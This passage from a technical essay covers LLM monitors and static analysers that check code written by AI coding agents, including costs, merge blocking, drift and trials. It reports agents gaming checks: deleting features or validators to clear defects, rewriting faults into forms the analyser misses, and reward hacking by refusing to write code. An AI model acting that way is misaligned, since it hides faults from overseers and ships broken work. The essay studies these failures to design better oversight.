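added faults × harm avoided per fault > added alarms × cost of a review

The harm avoided should include only harm that would occur without the monitor. If ordinary code review would have caught a third of these faults, the harm avoided is a third lower. The cost of running the monitor belongs on the right-hand side, though it is often small compared with the cost of people's time.

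Reviewers read 8.3 flags from monitor A for each added fault, and 4.8 from monitor B. If a review costs $30, A pays for itself when the average added fault would have cost more than $249, and B when it would have cost more than $144. B is the better choice because both monitors raise 950 false alarms and B's 120 extra flags are all correct.

The average number of flags per added fault can mislead a team that is setting a threshold. Suppose that lowering B's threshold would double its false alarms to 1,900 and raise its added faults from 250 to 290. The last 40 faults would require 990 more reviews, or about 25 each, so the lower threshold makes sense only if a fault costs more than about $740. The average would still look acceptable, at 7.6 flags per fault.

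The same rule applies in reverse to a warning filter. The filter based on the Claude Opus 4 results saves 1,858 reviews and loses 72 faults, or about 26 reviews saved per fault lost. It saves money only if a fault costs less than about $770. A company should therefore add monitor B and filter the analyser's warnings if its faults cost $500 each, but add monitor B without the filter if they cost $2,000 each.

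Harm also varies by type of fault. Exposing every customer's invoices could do far more harm than a memory leak in an internal tool. A team that uses one average harm for both will probably spend too much time on leaks and too little on permission faults, so it should do the calculation separately for each type.

Review may also become less effective as the number of alarms grows, because people who read mostly false alarms start to skim. The figure of 4.8 flags per fault holds only if a reviewer examines B's thousandth flag as carefully as the first.

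### Who may block a merge

A flag can block a merge outright, send the change to a person, or leave a comment that the developer may ignore. Tencent combines the first two. BkCheck gates every commit, but people decide whether each alarm is real.

Suppose a share p of some group of flags is correct. Blocking without review costs W for every sound change that it stops. A review costs R each time, and reviewers miss a share m of the faults, each of which causes harm H. Blocking is then cheaper than review if

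(1 − p)·W < R + p·m·H

or, solved for p, if p > (W − R)/(W + m·H). If a wrong block costs the company $200, a review $30 and a missed fault $2,000, and reviewers miss a tenth of the faults, blocking is cheaper when more than 42.5 per cent of the flags are correct.

| Who flags the change | Correct flags with A | Correct flags with B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both | 86% | 72% |
| Analyser only | 1.6% | 16% |
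| Monitor only | 13% | 23% |

By this measure, only changes that both checkers flag should be blocked automatically. Changes that only one flags should go to a person, although reviewing those that only the analyser flags, and A does not, would barely be worth the effort, since it takes 61 reviews to find one fault. Verdicts that are almost always correct, such as a syntax error or a failed test of a firm requirement, can block a merge by themselves.

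The best argument for letting a monitor block code on its own is that sometimes nobody is available to review it. GPT-5.5's low miss rate in Yang's study, for example, depended on a person acting on its requests for review, and there is no such person when an agent merges code overnight. A monitor may also be the only automatic check for missing authorisation, and developers can ignore a comment more easily than a block. The formula also supports blocking when the harm is great. If a missed fault costs $20,000, the threshold for blocking falls to about 8 per cent, low enough that even a flag from the monitor alone would justify a block.

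If a monitor can block a change, a wrong block is harder to contest because the developer can't look up the rule behind the score. The monitor's verdict can also vary from run to run, and its precision can change without warning when the supplier updates the model or a new coding agent changes the mix of faults. A compromise is to let the monitor hold a change for a limited time and require a named person to release it.

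Letting the monitor overrule a checker is riskier than letting it add a block, because developers complain about a wrong block but nobody looks again at a dismissed warning. The company would therefore need to read a random sample of the dismissals. Of the 1,858 warnings that its filter would dismiss, 72 are real, so a sample of 200 should contain about eight real warnings. Reading the sample would take about 65 hours and show that the filter was dismissing between 40 and 140 real faults.

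The case for letting a model overrule a checker is strongest where alarms are plentiful and the model judges them well. At Tencent, more than 90 per cent of all alarms were false when Du and colleagues counted the records they had excluded. Most filters did best on division-by-zero alarms and worst on null-pointer alarms, so a team could let a filter dismiss division-by-zero alarms but only rank null-pointer ones. It should never let a model overrule a parser, because the judge in Fetanat's study approved a lot of invalid code.

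A monitor can also justify blocking a merge by writing a test that exposes the fault. If it flags the second version of the invoice page, it can write a test in which customer 7 requests customer 8's invoice. Once a person has confirmed that invoices are private, the failing test can block the merge, and no one has to rely on the monitor's score. The test stays in the suite and will catch the same fault on that page if a later change reintroduces it.

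## What changes when the coding agent acts on the checkers' warnings

In a pipeline like GitHub's, the analyser's warnings go first to the coding agent. The agent revises its code and runs the checkers again, often several times, and the monitor receives only the revision that passes.

Suppose the agent submits the first version of the invoice page and the analyser reports the SQL injection. The agent rewrites the query to pass the number separately but leaves out the condition on `owner`, which produces the second version of the page. The analyser gives no warning about this version, so the repair has replaced a fault that the analyser catches with one that it misses.

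A test set of first drafts doesn't contain this fault, even if evaluators remove every draft that the analyser flagged. Suppose the company's agent revises all 2,500 flagged changes until the warnings disappear. It repairs 540 of the 600 real faults but rewrites the other 60 in a form that the analyser doesn't recognise. It also introduces new faults that the analyser can't detect into 125 other changes. That leaves the monitor 585 faults to catch, including 400 that the analyser missed from the start and 185 that come from revisions.

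If w is the share of these faults that come from revisions, and r3 is the monitor's recall on them, then

residual recall in the loop = (1 − w)·r2 + w·r3

Here w is 0.32. If monitor B flags only 40 per cent of the faults from revisions, its residual recall is 55 per cent instead of the 62.5 per cent measured on first drafts. The loop may still be worth running because it removes 540 faults without human help. However, r3 can be measured only on revised code.

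### Warnings during generation

An ordinary compiler needs a complete program. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for Rust that closes an unfinished program and fills the gaps with placeholders, so the compiler can check the code while the model is still writing it. If the compiler finds an error that no continuation could repair, the model starts again with the error message in its prompt.

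In the tests, seven models translated C libraries into Rust and wrote code using recently changed libraries. Without feedback, an average of 65.9 per cent of outputs failed to compile. The average fell to 20.7 per cent with feedback after each complete draft, and to 13.1 per cent when the models also received feedback during writing. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8's translations. The table's middle row can be derived from the other two.

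| Outcome | No feedback | Feedback after drafts | Feedback during and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Does not compile | 51.8% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| Compiles but fails the tests | 16.2% | 31.5% | 35.1% |
| Passes the tests | 32.0% | 61.0% | 62.3% |

Feedback nearly doubled the share of correct programs, but it also doubled the share that compiled and were still wrong. The proportion of failures that compiled rose from about a quarter without feedback to 93 per cent with both kinds. A monitor that runs after the compiler has to find the failures that compile.

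A static analyser can also guide a model while it generates code. In *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models*, Shao, Cardei and colleagues (2026) used a model that starts from a fully masked program and fills it in over many steps. At some steps, an analyser checked the provisional program, and the system masked any flagged region again so that the model could rewrite it. On the benchmark CWEval, the share of programs that were both secure and working rose from 12 to 34 per cent.

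On a second benchmark, LLMSecEval+, the share of programs that were secure rose from 55 to 81 per cent, but the share that were both secure and working rose only from 15 to 25 per cent. The share that were secure but did not work therefore grew from 40 to 56 per cent. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the analyser may miss vulnerabilities, and its feedback can't help the model avoid the ones it misses.

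### Warnings after a draft

Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, had GPT-4o write Python for 470 security-sensitive tasks. They checked the code with Bandit, a security analyser, and Pylint, a linter, inserted the warnings at the relevant lines, and asked the model to fix them, repeating this for up to ten rounds. The table gives the results when the model saw all the warnings at once.

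| Share of programs | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| With a security issue | 44.7% | 14.3% |
| With a style issue | 84.2% | 12.3% |
| With a reliability warning | 54.6% | 10.8% |
| With a maintainability issue | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| With an error reported by Pylint | 20.4% | 14.5% |
| Passing the functional tests | 38.2% | 47.8% |

The first five rows come from the tools that supplied the feedback, so they show how well the model met those tools' checks. Only the last row is independent of them, and it improved much less. An earlier study that Blyth and colleagues cite, which also gave the model feedback from Bandit, had a similar result. The share of programs that Bandit flagged as vulnerable fell from 40.2 to 7.4 per cent, while the number of issues that CodeQL reported fell by only 30.8 per cent, though the two figures may come from different runs.

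One of their examples shows how a warning can disappear without a working repair. The original function counted the rows of a SQLite table by joining the table's name into an SQL query. GPT-4o replaced the name with a separate parameter, the standard remedy for SQL injection. But SQLite accepts parameters only for values, not table names, so the new query always fails and the function returns no count.

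A revision that failed its tests could not replace one that passed them. If both failed, the system kept the one with the lower weighted total of warnings. A style issue added 3 points and a minor security flaw 10, so a revision that cleared four style issues and added a minor security flaw counted as an improvement. About 5 per cent of the proposed revisions had more security flaws than the code they revised, not counting any new flaws that the tools could not detect.

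*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) looks for such hidden damage in code that models refine repeatedly. Static analysis showed a degradation rate of between 4.2 and 10.5 per cent for three models. A language model's review put the loss of reliability at 42.5 per cent for GPT-5-Nano and 46.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. The figures differ partly because the two methods measure different things, and the reviewing model may have raised false alarms. Even so, a stable count of analyser warnings is poor evidence that repeated revision is harmless.

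### Repaired or merely removed

An agent can also clear a warning by deleting the code that caused it. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests (proposed changes) to ten open-source projects and left five others sound. Most defects broke a project's own rules. For example, a data-handling module imported one that handles web pages, or a new command lacked its required test.

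Nine free analysis tools with standard settings together detected 8 of the 31 defects. The Rust compiler and its linter, Clippy, found six, Semgrep two, and Pylint and SonarQube one each, with some overlap. The other five tools found none. CodeAssure, a commercial checker, detected all 31, but Wynter works for the company that makes it, and CodeAssure was configured with the rules that the planted defects broke. As Wynter says, the comparison mainly shows the value of writing down a project's rules.

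Three Claude models then worked on each pull request five times in each of three arrangements. In the first, the agent reviewed the change alone and fixed whatever it found. In the second, it received CodeAssure's findings, with locations and repair goals. In the third, CodeAssure also flagged the removal of any file that the pull request had added. The table covers the 125 runs on defective pull requests in each arrangement.

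| Agent | Defect gone | Repaired: code builds and keeps its feature | Feature removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Haiku 4.5, alone | 48 | 32 | 13 |
| Haiku 4.5, findings | 108 | 67 | 19 |
| Haiku 4.5, findings and deletion check | 114 | 86 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5, alone | 90 | 57 | 31 |
| Sonnet 5.5, findings | 121 | 87 | 29 |
| Sonnet 5.5, findings and deletion check | 120 | 113 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1, alone | 100 | 56 | 44 |
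| Fable 5.1, findings | 125 | 106 | 17 |
| Fable 5.1, findings and deletion check | 125 | 116 | 0 |

Working alone, Fable, the largest model, removed the defect in 80 per cent of its runs but properly repaired it in only 45 per cent. In most of the other runs that removed the defect, it had deleted the new feature. The findings raised the repair rate for every model, but without the deletion check they hardly reduced feature deletions by Sonnet and increased those by Haiku. The check's effect on proper repairs was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet, but not for Fable.

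The check also had gaps. Across all arrangements, 21 supposed repairs in Python kept the file but deleted a validator, the code that checks incoming data. The validator had imported something the project's rules forbade, so deleting it satisfied the rule but left data unchecked, a flaw of omission like the missing condition on the invoice page. Another 50 repairs, all in Rust or C++, did not compile. The agents had no compiler to run, and most pipelines would have caught these failures.

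An agent can do worse with an incomplete warning than with none. One pull request broke four calls to the same function, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. Without the warning, Haiku repaired the defect in all five runs. With it, Haiku fixed only the reported call in four of five runs, leaving three broken calls in code that the checker now passed. The two larger models repaired all four calls every time.

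Wynter's team also wrote the program that scored the runs. Outsiders can check the statistics but need a confidentiality agreement to see the code changes. The deletions by agents working alone are less open to suspicion than the product's success rate, since they involved no checker. Automatic review by GitHub Copilot, tried with Haiku and Sonnet, did not significantly change the repair rate, but Wynter ran it with default settings and no extra rules.

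A safety monitor will not normally flag a deleted feature, because no faulty code remains. The company should therefore record repairs and removals separately, and run tests that fail if the requested feature is missing.

### A checker's verdict as a training reward

Developers can also use the checker to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many programs, each program receives a reward, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that received high rewards. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), for instance, lowers the reward for programs that pass their tests but trigger serious Bandit findings. A program receives the same reward whether it is safe or has flaws that Bandit misses, so the model may learn to write either kind.

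*PurpCode* reports a simple form of this problem. Its models learned that a response without code always counted as secure. The revised training setup gave the full reward only to responses that contained secure code and 0.8 to refusals, since the models still had to refuse malicious requests.

Suppose the company trains its agent against the analyser. Of the 600 faults that the analyser used to catch, the agent now avoids 330, still produces 150 in their old form, and produces 120 in a form that the analyser misses. Detected faults fall by 75 per cent and all faults by 33 per cent, but the number of faults the analyser misses rises from 400 to 520. Its recall on the agent's code drops from 60 to 22 per cent, although its rules have not changed.

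*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) calls static analysers ill-suited to this kind of training, partly because they cover too few weaknesses. It replaces them with a learned model that judges whether the code contains a specified weakness. This can widen the coverage, but the coding model may then fit the learned model's mistakes instead. A company should therefore keep its pipeline's monitor out of the reward. Otherwise, a lack of warnings from the monitor would be as weak a sign that the agent's code is safe as a lack of warnings from the analyser.

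A reward based on running the code is harder to earn with code that only looks secure. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that apparent security progress can differ from results on held-out tests, both when agents repair code repeatedly and when they learn from a reward. To address this, the paper proposes FALCON, which bases each verdict on a reproducible attack. Used as a reward, FALCON improved held-out results both alone and combined with static analysis, so static warnings can still be useful in training if they aren't the only signal.

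*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor using the results of running code. One group of models writes patches for real web applications, some with a hidden weakness and some without, and another group reviews them. The writer gets no reward for a patch unless it builds, passes the tests and completes its task. A patch meant to be vulnerable must also let a real exploit succeed in an isolated container, and a patch meant to be sound must let none succeed. The reviewers' reward depends on these outcomes. A static taint check labels the type of weakness for reporting only, so neither group can increase its reward by learning the limits of the analyser's rules.

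The smaller of the two reviewers, with 7 billion parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 64.8 per cent on four applications that it had not seen in training. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of sound patches passed, and guessing gives 50 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples gave 59.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 60.4 per cent without further training. The larger reviewer, which searched whole projects, found 23 of 172 published vulnerabilities, compared with 10 after ordinary fine-tuning.

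These absolute scores are modest, and the main comparisons are with other models, so they don't show how many of the detected faults an analyser would have missed. Models can also learn to fit the limits of what execution tests. The exploits cover known classes of weakness at 246 prepared places in seven applications, and a reviewer trained on them isn't rewarded for finding a fault that no exploit demonstrates.

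### How the overlap drifts

The overlap between monitor and analyser also changes without any training, when the analyser is updated. In the study by Tang and colleagues, CodeQL set-ups from 2021, 2024 and 2026 raised warnings on 7.1, 13.1 and 20.7 per cent of the vulnerable snapshots. If a monitor flagged half of the vulnerable snapshots independently of CodeQL, the share that it flagged and CodeQL missed would fall from 46 to 40 per cent. Much of that fall could reflect extra warnings rather than better detection, because the share of repaired snapshots with warnings rose by about as much, from 7.5 to 21.3 per cent. The set-ups also differed in how they read the code, so the figures don't isolate the effect of new rules.

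Changes in the code also affect the results. The same 2021 set-up had an F1 between about 0.16 and 0.20 on code from 2016 to 2020, but only about 0.02 on code from 2024. The projects differed from year to year, so Tang and colleagues also compared pairs of years within the same projects. The 2024 set-up did worse on the later code at every gap from one to nine years, by up to 0.16. Two of the three releases of Infer did better on later code on average, so there is no general rate at which analysers get worse on newer code.

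Sometimes an analyser receives no source code at all. Tang and colleagues found projects that stored compiled files next to their source. When a build script found these files, it skipped compilation as already done, which left CodeQL with nothing to analyse. In a controlled test, adding one such file was enough to cause this, and the script still reported success. An agent that accidentally commits a compiled file could therefore move a whole project into the residual set.

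The people or agents who write the code may also learn the rules. In *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues studied five rules that Amazon's analyser applied during code review. The usual measure of a rule's value is its fix rate, the share of warnings that developers act on before merging. Luo and colleagues object that this favours rules whose warnings are easy to fix. A developer who can't change an encryption method in the current project may still choose a better one in the next, and the fix rate would not count that improvement.

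Luo and colleagues count true negatives, which are changes that use the functions a rule covers without triggering it. This measure would also help with agents. If warnings about SQL queries fall while the agent writes as many queries as before, it has either learned to write them properly or found a form that doesn't trigger the rule. If it has stopped writing queries that the rule can detect, both the warnings and the true negatives will fall. Luo and colleagues don't treat a true negative as proof that the code is correct, so human review is still needed to distinguish learning from evasion.

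### Measuring the monitor in use

The company should first have the monitor score every change without showing the scores to the agent or reviewers, or using them to decide merges. Once the agent sees the monitor's warnings, it will start revising its code to satisfy the monitor, and evaluators can no longer measure the original recall. The log should hold every draft, warning and revision so that evaluators can compare the monitor's scores before and after each repair. Separate staff can check the highest-scoring changes before release so that serious faults don't reach customers during the measurement.

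The next step is to have people review a random sample of the code that passed, sampling revised changes separately. In the example, 7.4 per cent of the 2,500 revised changes are faulty, compared with 2.3 per cent of the 17,500 that never triggered a warning. A sample of 500 from each group should contain about 37 faults among the revised changes and 11 among the others. A simple random sample of 1,000 from all the code that passed would contain about 29 faults, but only nine would be in revised changes, too few to estimate r3.

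The company has to repeat the residual test whenever the analyser's rules, the coding model, the agent's instructions or the monitor change. Tang and colleagues advise teams to try a new analyser release on fixes from their own history before adopting it, comparing the relevant warnings, the code analysed, error messages and running time. If the pipeline has a repair loop, the company also has to give the agent a fixed set of tasks again, let it respond to the new warnings, and label the results. Stored code can show, for example, that a new rule about private tables catches 80 more faults, but not whether the agent will respond by restoring the ownership check or by moving the query into a function that the rule doesn't cover.

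### Switching the monitor off at random

A silent run can't show how people and agents behave once the monitor's warnings have consequences. Reviewers may read less carefully because they expect the monitor to catch mistakes, and the agent may learn to write code that the monitor passes. To measure the net effect, the company can switch the monitor off for a random share of low-risk changes, then have people look for faults in both groups without knowing which changes were monitored.

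If low-risk changes are faulty as often as the rest, and the company fixes every fault that monitor B flags, then 2.9 per cent of changes would be faulty without the monitor and 1.3 per cent with it. Having an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference would require reviewing about 1,230 changes in each group, which would take roughly 800 hours at the pace of the audit mentioned earlier.

In this example, the trial would expose users to about 20 faults that the monitor would have caught. The company can prevent most of the harm by holding the sampled changes back from release until the reviewers have read them. It should also keep every other check running and exclude any change that touches payments, permissions or personal data, such as a change to the invoice page.

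These precautions don't remove the objection entirely, since reviewers miss faults and a change that looks low-risk may not be. They also limit what the trial can show, because people may rely on the monitor differently when the stakes are higher. But leaving the monitor on everywhere is also risky. If reviewers relax so much that the extra faults they miss outnumber the extra faults the monitor catches, users are worse off, and nobody would find out without a comparison group.

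The trial is worth its risk when the company plans to cut back human review because it has a monitor, or when the agent receives the monitor's flags. If a flag only sends a change to an extra reviewer, and nothing else in the process has changed, the silent run and the random sample already give a good estimate of the benefit, so there is little reason to accept even 20 faults.

The reviewers who approve merges should know when the monitor is off. Otherwise they may rely on a check that isn't running, which would make the monitor look more useful than it is. Habits also carry over from one change to the next, so switching the monitor off for whole teams for several weeks gives a cleaner comparison than switching it off change by change. But changes from one team resemble each other, so this design needs a larger sample of changes.
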